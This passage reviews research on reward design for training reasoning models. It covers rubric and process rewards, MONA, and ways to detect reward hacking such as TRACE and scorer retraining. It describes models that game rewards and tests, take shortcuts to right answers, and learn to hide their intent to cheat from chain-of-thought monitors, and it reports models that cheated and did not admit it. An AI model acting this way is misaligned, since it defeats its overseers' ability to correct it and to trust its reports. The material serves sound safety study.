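Giving the bonus to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, made replies extremely long and sharply reduced test accuracy. Adding a length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct solutions avoided both problems. This comparison is good evidence for restricting the bonus to correct solutions, but it doesn't test clipping or the shrinking weight. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three versions of DIVER averaged between 42.3% and 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO baseline without the bonus.

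When every solution in a group is wrong, a clipped bonus can still determine the whole update, but a bonus given only for correct answers can't. When every solution is right, the conditional bonus determines the whole update, and the policy may find an easy way to earn it. Suppose a correct solution has four formulas, one of which is unique in its group. Adding four irrelevant formulas that no other solution contains raises its formula diversity from 1/4 to 5/8. The solution still qualifies for the bonus because its answer is correct, and clipping only limits the gain.

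Hu and colleagues also say that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because they derive it from a potential. But the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end, and theirs is the diversity of the finished solution, so the terms add up to an ordinary diversity bonus. The condition on correctness provides the protection instead.

Clipping suits terms with a natural ceiling. Reward models trained on human preferences often have none, so *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes their scores through a bounded function. It compares a reply's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference replies to the same prompt:

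$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the reply to a reference reply. The function is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens as the reply's lead grows. With one reference, raising the lead from 0 to 2 points increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 4 to 8 points adds less than 0.02, so the policy gains little from extreme scores, which are often the least reliable.

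Bounding the reward doesn't change which of two replies to the same prompt scores higher, so an overrated reply still beats a good one. GRPO can also undo part of the benefit. If every reply in a group scores far above the reference, dividing by the group's small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. The bound is still useful when the designer combines several terms, because an extreme score on one term can't outweigh all the others.

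### Rubrics as many small terms

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the main side effects". A language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met ($s_k = 1$) or not ($s_k = 0$), and the reward is usually the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Rubrics let designers train models on questions with no single correct answer, so there is often no correctness check to use as a gate.

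In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge may wrongly accept that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

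At checkpoints every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. The table gives the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

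With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies followed the same pattern. Both judges made similar kinds of errors. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited content that the answer had not stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. After training in the medical domain with the stronger judge, panel models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same panel models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

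The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, so a long answer that mentioned everything could score well despite false claims. Answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims as training went on.

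Mahmoud and colleagues claim only a correlation here. They trained each configuration once and used only language models as judges. But weak judges don't easily explain the reversal, since the same three models gave opposite preferences when asked a different question.

### Repairing the rubric or how it is added up

If the weights give errors too little importance, a designer can add criteria that penalise them or change the weighted sum itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) focuses on the sum, which most other rubric methods leave unchanged even when they improve the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check criteria where possible, shows the judge only the evidence it needs, and normalises the scores separately before combining them.

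A rubric can have a gate too, if a program can check something essential. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) trained agents to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. A judge that read only the text could give partial credit to plain text saved under a Word file name. The researchers therefore gave no reward unless the file was valid:

$$R = \mathbb{I}[\text{valid file}] \cdot R_{\text{rubric}}$$

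The training reward kept improving with the gate, but without it the reward collapsed after step 40 and the policy's outputs suddenly became much more random. So the gate stabilised training, but the ungated run doesn't fit the usual pattern of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while quality falls.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric from the reward, choosing a new part at every training step. All solutions in a group were scored on the same criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini judged solutions during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently scored the policy on separate benchmarks.

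With the full rubric, Qwen3-8B's independent score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score for the same benchmark answers kept rising and reached 72%. The next table gives average independent scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria removed at each step | Medical (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
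| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed peak scores on medical questions, so its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The advantage lasted through two passes over the training data. However, each condition had only one run, and even with dropout the science scores fell by more than 16 points from their peak.

It isn't obvious why this works. Before GRPO normalises the rewards, removing criteria at random only scales down the expected advantage, so a template that satisfies three generic criteria keeps the same average advantage relative to other answers. The removal also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow exploits more than it slows broad improvements, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

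Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a group raises that chance to 50%. Grouping similar criteria further improved the independent scores.

The same study offers some support for Verma's doubts about weights. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the solutions in a group differ, made the problem worse, with a medical score of 27.0% compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. However, POW3R is only one way of choosing weights.

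*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) changes the criteria during training. It compares responses from the current policy with those from a reference policy and uses the differences to write new criteria, so a designer can penalise faults that appear only after training begins. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks. The policy can still exploit the new criteria, but it has less time to do so before the rubric changes.

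### Has anyone tested the number of terms?

No published experiment appears to vary the number of reward terms while keeping their total weight, the scorer and the rest of training fixed. Yang and colleagues claim that each extra term gives the policy something new to exploit, but they did not run such a test.

In the *Rubric Dropout* study, randomly removing 20% to 50% of the criteria at each training step gave scores on medical questions at or above those of the full rubric, while removing 60% lowered the score by 0.5 points. But the selection changed at every step, so all the criteria still influenced training. A policy trained on a permanently shorter rubric could ignore whatever the designer left out, and might do worse.

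Verma's comparisons change the content of the reward as well as the number of terms. His single-term reward collapsed and his five-term sum did not, which is evidence against the rule that fewer terms are safer. He also planned to remove the behavioural terms one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, he paused the run without the tool-call penalty near step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty hadn't started.

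Some added terms reduce the exploits they target. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on medical questions, using a composite reward meant to discourage giving the answer directly and breaking the required structure. Both exploits became less common while accuracy stayed good. The study focused on these two behaviours, so it can't rule out new exploits elsewhere.

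Other controlled experiments vary the reward or the training setup. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to the judge to see how they lead to hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and varies the reward design, training algorithm and model size (2 to 32 billion parameters).

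Rubrics would allow a fairly simple, direct test of how the number of reward terms affects quality. Researchers could train separate policies on fixed random subsets of, say, 5, 10 and 20 criteria, with the same judge and total weight, and measure quality without the rubric. They would need several subsets of each size, because the effect of one badly written criterion could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of having more terms.

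## Whether to reward the reasoning at all

Most of the exploits described so far depend on a reward for something other than the final answer. A designer could avoid them by rewarding only correct answers, as DeepSeek mostly did when it trained its reasoning model R1. But a policy can also exploit an answer check by reaching the right answer without valid reasoning. Some researchers expect rewards for reasoning to make models easier to oversee, while others worry that such rewards teach models to hide what they are doing.

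### Right answers without a derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after training it with PPO to produce correct final answers, with no reward for the reasoning. One problem asked for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two wrong guesses, the model wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for *n* = 1, and later declared it the only solution. A reward based only on the final answer gives this response full marks.

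The researchers call such a jump to the right result a Miracle Step. Annotators found 21 of them among 131 flaws in solutions with correct answers. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

To see where the jumps came from, the team made the model answer with no working and collected its 64 likeliest answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. Guessing can't easily explain this, since 64 random guesses at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems where the policy had made a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems where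 its solution had other flaws. This suggests that the model sometimes remembers an answer from its earlier training and inserts it when the derivation fails, although Mang and colleagues present this as a correlation.

Newer models take shortcuts too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines solution hacking as reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Across mathematics, physics and chemistry, the paper reports such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Among answers counted as correct on the harder problems, GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, had the highest share of shortcuts (44.1%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (8.2%).

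These rates are uncertain because a panel of language models flagged the shortcuts. Compared with expert labels, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the expert sample. But with those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever the true rate was below about 30%. If the true rate were 10%, the panel would report about 21%. The panel evidently made fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of solutions. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

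The definition also covers some valid reasoning. In one flagged solution, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers, and found six primes with the right product. The model avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but its answer was fully justified because a number has only one prime factorisation.

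The study didn't train any models, so it can't show that rewarding final answers caused the shortcuts. Newer models mostly took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT-5. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the fourth.

### Grading the derivation

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a score for the whole derivation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as justifying each step and checking conditions. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions from 0 to 10 using the rubric. They then trained a second policy on these scores for 200 steps, with the other settings unchanged.

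| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that didn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This measure is generous because it requires only one sound solution per problem. The exam also has only 30 problems. Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the scorer's training examples and judged the final solutions, so the policy could have learned what Gemini accepts. That is less likely because Gemini's verdicts agreed well with those of human experts and didn't favour the rubric-trained policy, so the drop in unsound solutions looks real.

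The rise in harmless errors is harder to interpret. Solutions grew longer during training, and Mang and colleagues think that more detail leaves more room for small mistakes. They argue that the policy wasn't exploiting length, because longer solutions were less likely to be judged correct and sound. But that would also be true if the scorer overrated long solutions, so the useful comparison would be between length and the rubric score itself.

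The experiment supports grading the reasoning against criteria written for each problem, which differs from adding an ordinary PRM. The rubric scorer had an F1 score of 0.69 at finding right answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 0.38 for an open 7-billion-parameter PRM. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave its top score were flawed. Training was also short and may have ended before hacking could appear, since PURE's policy took about 270 steps to start hacking its PRM. Together with ScalePRM's gain over verified answers, the result shows that a reward for reasoning can beat an answer check, at least in small models and for a limited time.

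### The older safety argument

Early interest in process supervision was partly about safety. Lightman and his co-authors at OpenAI argued in 2023 that a model trained only on results may find methods people can't follow, while rewarding each step encourages reasoning that people understand and endorse. They added that process supervision also performed better, so there was no trade-off between safety and performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision. That gain came from using the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model.

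*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that nobody can verify that a model's written reasoning was necessary for its answer, which weakens the argument. The test by Mang and colleagues makes this concern more concrete. If a model can often produce the answer with no working, a derivation that scores well may be a justification written for an answer the model already had. An overseer could then endorse every step of a derivation that had little influence on the answer.

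### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the safety argument into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets exploits that need several steps, none of which is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so a step that prepares a later exploit becomes more likely. MONA credits each step only with its own reward $r_t$ and an overseer's approval $a_t$:

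$$\text{ordinary credit} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA credit} = r_t + a_t$$

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The policy can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Approval is a kind of shaping term, but its aim is opposite to that of the potential-based terms described earlier, which preserve the best policy even if it is an exploit. MONA ignores later rewards so that training no longer reinforces exploits that depend on them.

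In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the program. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of those same tests that it passed. The policy could therefore make the second step easier by writing correct but trivial tests in the first. With invented numbers, the incentives look like this:

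| Tests written | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten policies with each method. The ordinary policies learned to write simple tests, earned high rewards, and did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA policies earned lower rewards in training but did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back training assigned credit for a reward. The demonstration is somewhat artificial because the task has only two steps and the researchers had told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

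MONA does not prevent exploits that earn reward in one step. For example, a program in the same task could hard-code the expected test outputs. Many PRM exploits, including harmless openings and filler steps, also earn their scores immediately.

The approval also has to come from judgement rather than results. In a different task, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by letting a fixed model finish the job and scoring the outcome, and multi-step hacking returned. This rules out step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from sampled continuations.

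MONA's drawback is that the policy can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. The paper's example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. MONA will almost by definition get less reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues meant it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. In a small grid world, they also found that when approval was less accurate, training had to count more of the future rewards, which brings back the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

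### Why DeepSeek left process rewards out

*DeepSeekMath* had used step scores, but *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) gave three reasons for not using a PRM. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished answers, but found that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation.

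Later experiments support all three concerns. Policies split and merged steps to raise their scores, sampling-based labeling marked wrong steps as right, and several policies hacked their PRMs within a few hundred updates. DeepSeek went too far in calling hacking inevitable, since some runs with bounded rewards and format checks finished without a visible collapse. DeepSeek also published no results from its own PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how good its scorer was.

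DeepSeek's best evidence was R1-Zero, which it trained without a PRM, using rewards only for correct answers and for format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, so step rewards are clearly not necessary for learning long chains of reasoning. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, even though this slightly lowered performance.

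Proofs are different because they have no short final answer for a program to match. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade whole proofs and used its grades as a reward. DeepSeek's choice of whether to reward the reasoning seems to have depended on whether the task offered a good way to check the answer.

### Does outcome training need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Training on outcomes therefore need not take far more data, even though one score for a whole solution seems to contain much less information than a score for each step.

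Coverage means that the training data already contains the situations and actions that the policies under consideration would produce. A common measure is the largest ratio between how often one of those policies takes an action in a situation and how often this happens in the data:

$$C = \max_{\pi,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_\pi(s,a)}{P_{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

If $C$ is 10, no policy takes any step more than ten times as often as it appears in the data. The worry about outcome rewards came from comparing whole solutions instead of single steps. A new policy that makes each of 20 steps twice as likely makes the whole solution $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

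In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so $C$ can be small even when the ratio for whole games is enormous. This doesn't help much with language models. If the state is the whole text so far, each state has only one history, and the ratio at the last step is the ratio for the complete solution. Good coverage then requires data that includes solutions like the best policy's at a reasonable rate. The data doesn't meet this requirement on hard problems where every sampled solution is wrong, and those are the problems where designers most want step rewards.

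A polynomial factor can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, 100 steps would multiply the data requirement by 10,000. Still, the theorem makes it less likely that step labels have a fundamental advantage, and Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

They also prove that a policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM. The progress rewards described earlier are of this kind. With a fixed policy $\mu$ as the prover, the advantages along the solutions of another policy $\pi$ add up to

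$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu),$$

where $J$ is the average outcome reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, accurate advantages rank policies exactly as the outcome reward does, so they inherit the answer check's blind spot. A Miracle Step that raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 100% earns an advantage of 0.8. If the designer also wants sound reasoning, the reward has to include information that the answer check doesn't provide.

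### Penalising what the reasoning admits

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes includes an explicit intention to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). During training on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned two exploits that passed the tests without solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, detected 95% of these cases when it had access to the reasoning, but 60% when it had only the actions and outputs.

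The team then added a penalty to the reward based on the monitor's verdicts. A little training with this penalty produced a more capable model that cheated less. After more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat and the monitor stopped catching it.

A simple calculation may explain why the early benefit didn't last. Suppose cheating and honest success each earn 1, honest work succeeds 30% of the time, and the penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating is 1. Open cheating then earns 0, less than the 0.3 average for honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. At first the model mostly cheats openly, so the penalty discourages most of its cheating. Once unmentioned cheating appears often enough in training, it spreads because it earns the highest reward.

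Google found a similar pattern when it analysed a small existing training run in which the reward also put pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; passage quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The run wasn't part of any production model.

Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the numbers work out as follows:

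| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks therefore roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have reported a large improvement.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall in mentions. We can't tell whether the pressure also changed the amount of hacking, because the quoted passage gives no hacking rate for the comparison run.

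### Judging a step or penalising an admission

A reward for valid steps and a penalty for admissions both depend on the model's reasoning, but their effects differ when the model leaves something out. Suppose a solution to the pen problem contains the line "60 − 17 = 53". A scorer that checks validity marks this line down. Deleting it leaves a gap in the argument, which a good scorer also marks down, so the model does best by correcting the subtraction. Now suppose the reasoning includes "I can't work this out, so I'll guess". The model can avoid a penalty for that sentence by omitting it, even if it still guesses.

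The results from OpenAI and Google are therefore strong evidence against penalising admissions, but weak evidence against grading mathematical steps. The rubric experiment and ScalePRM show that grading steps can improve solutions, but neither tested whether the written steps reflect how the model found its answer. DeepSeek's objections and the theorem by Jia and colleagues concern whether step rewards are practical or necessary, and have little bearing on honesty.

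In practice the two kinds of reward overlap. A rubric that penalizes unjustified answers also penalizes an honest statement that the answer is a guess. A policy that has memorized the answer can raise its score by inventing a derivation. Mang and colleagues could test for this by repeating their no-working test on the rubric-trained policy. If it still answered as many questions correctly without working, while its derivations looked much sounder, some of the improvement would probably be in presentation.

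Designers can reduce the conflict by rewarding valid steps only in the solution the model presents, not in its private reasoning. A reader can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it. Leaving the private reasoning out of the reward would keep it available for monitoring. The separation isn't perfect, because the same network writes both texts and training on one can affect the other.

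Anthropic's experience suggests that even keeping the private reasoning out of the reward is difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 estimates that its reward calculations had accidentally included this reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An earlier estimate for Mythos was about 8%, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). Anthropic several times believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more. According to Mowshowitz, the company thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, although it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

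## Detecting exploitation and keeping the scorer reliable

A rising reward looks the same whether the solutions are improving or the policy has found an exploit. In the *ScalePRM* runs without a format check, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy collapsed. Developers therefore need other measurements to detect hacking, and ways to keep the scorer accurate as the policy changes.

### Signs of hacking during a run

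The most direct check is to test the policy regularly on held-out problems, using an answer grader not used in training. If the reward climbs while accuracy stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the scorer. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points with 500 problems and 9 points with the 30 problems from a year's two AIME exams, so a real 5-point drop can easily look like noise on a test set as small as AIME.

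Held-out accuracy also fails to detect exploitation when the test problems contain the same loophole as the training problems. If a formatting mistake leaks the answer into every prompt, accuracy rises along with the reward. One test is to change the leaked answer and see whether the policy's answer changes with it.

Step counts and text length are easy to record and more useful together. Padding of the kind Gao and colleagues saw raises the number of steps and shortens each one, while merging does the opposite, so words per step helps to distinguish them. Total length is a weaker sign because legitimate reasoning also often gets longer during training.

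Repetition is worth tracking separately for right and wrong answers. In PURE's late collapse, accuracy fell within five updates after repetition spread to right answers. A developer who checks the logs daily would miss this, so the alarm has to be automatic.

A stronger model can audit samples of the policy's work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and held-out tests added very little. Ambiguous cases are harder, and a judge from the same model family as the scorer may make the same mistakes.

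Asking the policy whether it cheated is much less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five attempted it (Constantin, July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

Somebody should also read the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 solutions use an exploit. A random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. If the exploit earns the highest scores, all of the top 50 use it. This method works less well when scores are bounded, because many good solutions may tie with the exploits. It then helps to start with solutions that have a high score and a wrong answer.

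### How early the reward is available

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect exploits even when the policy's written reasoning looks normal. The method is based on the idea that an exploit is usually easier than the task, so a policy that uses one can get the reward after only a little of its reasoning, while a policy that does the task needs most of it.

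TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and averages their rewards. It then plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and takes the area under the curve. With invented numbers:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
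| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Solution that uses a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The method needs a threshold. The researchers used the average area for the policy before training, on the assumption that it wasn't hacking yet.

To test TRACE, researchers planted loopholes in training set-ups. In one mathematics set-up, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem ID. In another, the answer check accepted any negative number. For programming, either the prompt contained a solution or the check accepted any program containing the word "else". The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models until their reward exceeded that of models trained without the loophole. They then labelled the hacked solutions by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one, or by scoring the solutions with a check that had no loophole.

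The researchers compared TRACE with monitors, language models that read the complete reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. Measured by F1 score, TRACE improved on the 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in programming.

| Qwen2.5-3B, leaked answers | TRACE (F1) | Monitor reading the reasoning (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
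| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

When only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the leak, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once hacking began. Reasoning length and KL divergence rose similarly with and without hacking, so neither worked as a warning sign.

TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. The team grouped solutions by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem IDs as the source of the answers. Grouping the solutions by the monitor's verdicts did not reveal this.

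The monitor did better when the exploit took more work. When the answer was leaked as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the policy had to write out the calculation, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch it. So the two methods suit different exploits.

TRACE has several weaknesses. A model that isn't hacking also gets a high score if it can solve easy problems without reasoning or keeps writing after it has found the answer. If the starting policy already hacks, the threshold is too high. One small model exploited the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores in training would teach the policy to delay its exploit until the end of the reasoning, though they did not test this.

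The loopholes in these experiments were in answer checks, and PRM rewards would behave differently. When the reward is the minimum step score, an empty opening that earns full reward does so immediately, so a version of TRACE should detect it. Padding under a summed reward earns its score gradually, so its curve could look like that of honest work.

### Retraining the scorer on new outputs

After detecting that the scorer has failed, the developer still has to fix it. The obvious fix is to collect solutions from the current policy, label them, and retrain the PRM on them. The labels have to come from something other than the PRM, because otherwise it would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

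PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), needs only final-answer labels. Its scorer is a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the score of a solution $y$ is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Training raises this score for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score splits into a reward for each token without step labels. The scorer can be updated on every batch the policy generates. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, a fixed scorer became worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones as training went on, while the updated scorer did not.

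*RL Tango* also trains its verifier alongside the policy, rewarding the verifier when its final verdict agrees with the answer check. *Cooper* (2025) updates a scoring model that compares answers with the correct one. Its positive examples are solutions that simple rules accept, because such rules are seldom wrong when they accept an answer. For negative examples, another language model rewrites correct solutions to make them wrong. Training collapsed with a fixed scorer and stayed stable with an updated one, although the gain in accuracy was small.

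All three methods need problems with known answers, and because the labels come from checking answers, the scorer learns the check's faults. A Miracle Step that leads to the right answer is labeled a success, so retraining makes the scorer give it a higher score.

Retraining can also be too slow. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of solutions and its frequency doubles with every update. After nine updates, it appears in about half of all solutions. If the developer retrains the scorer every ten updates, the scorer would not be trained on the exploit until nearly all solutions used it.

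*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a second model to write wrong steps that the PRM accepts, while the PRM learns to reject them. This can expose a weakness before the policy finds it, but only if the second model's steps exploit that weakness. Training a model to write wrong steps won't necessarily reveal, for example, that the PRM gives an empty opening a high score.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a scorer and policy that adapt to each other can develop shared blind spots instead of removing them. Verified answers reduce this risk because they give the scorer evidence that the policy can't influence by writing more persuasively. The risk is greater for open-ended tasks, where another language model usually supplies the labels.

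*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes reward hacking to PRMs that stay fixed while the policy changes. It adds that updating a PRM can take over 20 times as many sampled solutions as checking final answers. Its method still keeps the PRM fixed, but changes how the step scores are combined. It weights each step by a value that depends on the step's score and position, takes the weighted average, and divides the result by a quantity that grows with the number of steps.

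If all $n$ steps have the same score $p$, their reward works out to

$$r = \frac{p}{\ln(n+e)}.$$

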